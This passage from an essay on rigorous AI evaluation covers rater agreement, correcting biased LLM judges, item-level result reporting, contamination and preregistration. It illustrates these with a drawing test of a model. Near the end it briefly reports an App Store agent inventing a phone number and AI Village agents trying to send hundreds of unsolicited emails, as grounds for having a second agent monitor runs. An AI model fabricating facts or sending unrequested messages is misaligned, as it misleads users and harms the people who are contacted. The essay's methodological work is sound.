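where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect by chance. Suppose the graders' answers lead to the same verdict on 90% of the drawings, and each grader's answers pass 70%. Chance agreement is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, so kappa is 0.76, which is fairly good. If each had passed 95%, chance agreement would be 0.905, and the same 90% would give a kappa slightly below zero. Their agreement would then be no better than chance.

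Agreement between raters is often lower than people expect. Bean and colleagues had two experts review each of 46 randomly chosen papers and reported an average agreement of 0.524 on a similar measure. Researchers running a rigorous version should also register how they will handle disagreements, such as by asking a third person to grade, and what level of agreement would make them rewrite the instructions and start again with new objects.

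High agreement doesn't guarantee correct grades, and this matters most when the grader is a model. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which a slightly biased model graded systems that did not really differ. For several measures of agreement on five-point scales, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when the model's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that many researchers call "almost perfect". A plausible explanation is that a small bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when the grader is consistent, because there is less random variation to hide it.

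Arawjo recommends always correcting the model's scores with a smaller number of human ones. In its simplest form, the method (prediction-powered inference) estimates the true average as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is the model's score and $y$ is a person's. If the model passes 70% of 10,000 drawings, but on a random 200 of them it passes 8 points more than people do, the corrected figure is 62%. The drawing test would need separate corrections for upright and rotated pictures, in case the judge is more generous to one kind than to the other.

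A model judge is unnecessary for 600 drawings. If grading each one takes 20 seconds, two people can each grade the full set in under seven hours of combined work.

### Publish the failures, logs and costs

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* the month after the Microsoft report, recommends that researchers break down their results by the features that might affect performance and release the result for every item. One of its examples is a system that identified people's sex from photographs with 90% accuracy. The system was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, a difference that readers could not see from the average.

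A table of 60 rows would do this for the drawings. It might show that the model loses 60 points on animals and almost nothing on furniture, which would be more interesting than the average drop of 30. That finding would be exploratory unless the researchers had registered the comparison. Burnell and colleagues warn that splitting the data into small groups can produce meaningless patterns, and advise choosing the important features beforehand where possible.

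Test settings also affect scores. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Every Eval Ever* that different testers reported 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the same benchmark, MMLU, because they ran the test with different software. Batzner and colleagues have designed a standard format that records who ran a test, on which version of a model and with what settings, with an optional file for every prompt and answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that such files should be the norm, and have collected about 10 million responses to show that this is feasible.

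A rigorous version would publish failed predictions as well as failed drawings. *From Plato to Aristotle* has a table of every registered prediction and its outcome. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers should record when, why and how people helped the system, and what the run cost, because many results improve with a bigger budget. Readers can draw very different conclusions from a success that cost $20 and needed no help than from one that cost $20,000 and needed a person to step in every hour.

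### What rigour costs

Once the researchers publish their 60 objects, they become a benchmark that developers can train on. Burnell and colleagues want every item public, while Bean and colleagues want some held back to guard against contamination. Jiang and colleagues consider the problem manageable. For the drawings, the simplest answer is to publish everything and use 60 new objects for the next test. This would keep models from relying on memorised pictures, but developers could still train them on thousands of rotated TikZ drawings.

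New models also come out faster than careful studies can be finished. Just four companies released the 20 models in Thomas and colleagues' study within ten months. A team that spends half a year testing one model will probably publish results about an outdated one. But the team can rerun its protocol and code on newer models with far less work than it took to design them.

Strict rules about deviating from a registered plan can waste good data. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four registered studies of a language model. For the fourth, the authors had committed to calling every claim "descriptive only" if they recorded any deviation from the plan. They recorded one, so the paper gives no verdict on any of that study's claims. This is admirably honest, and it prevents authors from deciding which deviations matter. But IatroBench reports the deviation along with what the registered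 rule would have shown, which seems more useful to readers, at least when the authors can still run the registered analysis.

A strict protocol can also miss surprises, because people mostly notice what they have been told to record. The graders of the drawings would be asked to record the object and the position of its top, so they might not report a tail drawn on a horse's nose. After the App Store agent invented a phone number, Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent watch for unexpected behavior during the run, since some actions are hard to undo. For example, agents in the AI Village, a project that gives them open-ended goals, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

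These drawbacks are a good reason to keep exploration and confirmation separate rather than compromise between them. If Bubeck had needed to register every question, he might never have thought to remove the horn and turn the unicorn round. But researchers who can change the questions during the final test can keep going until they get the answer they want, perhaps without noticing. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a similar division, using open-ended tests to find the tasks that agents can't yet do and new benchmarks to measure them.

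An existence proof doesn't need the second stage, but the broader claims in Sparks of AGI did. The researchers had access to GPT-4 for about six months, and a test like this one would have taken them perhaps a week or two.
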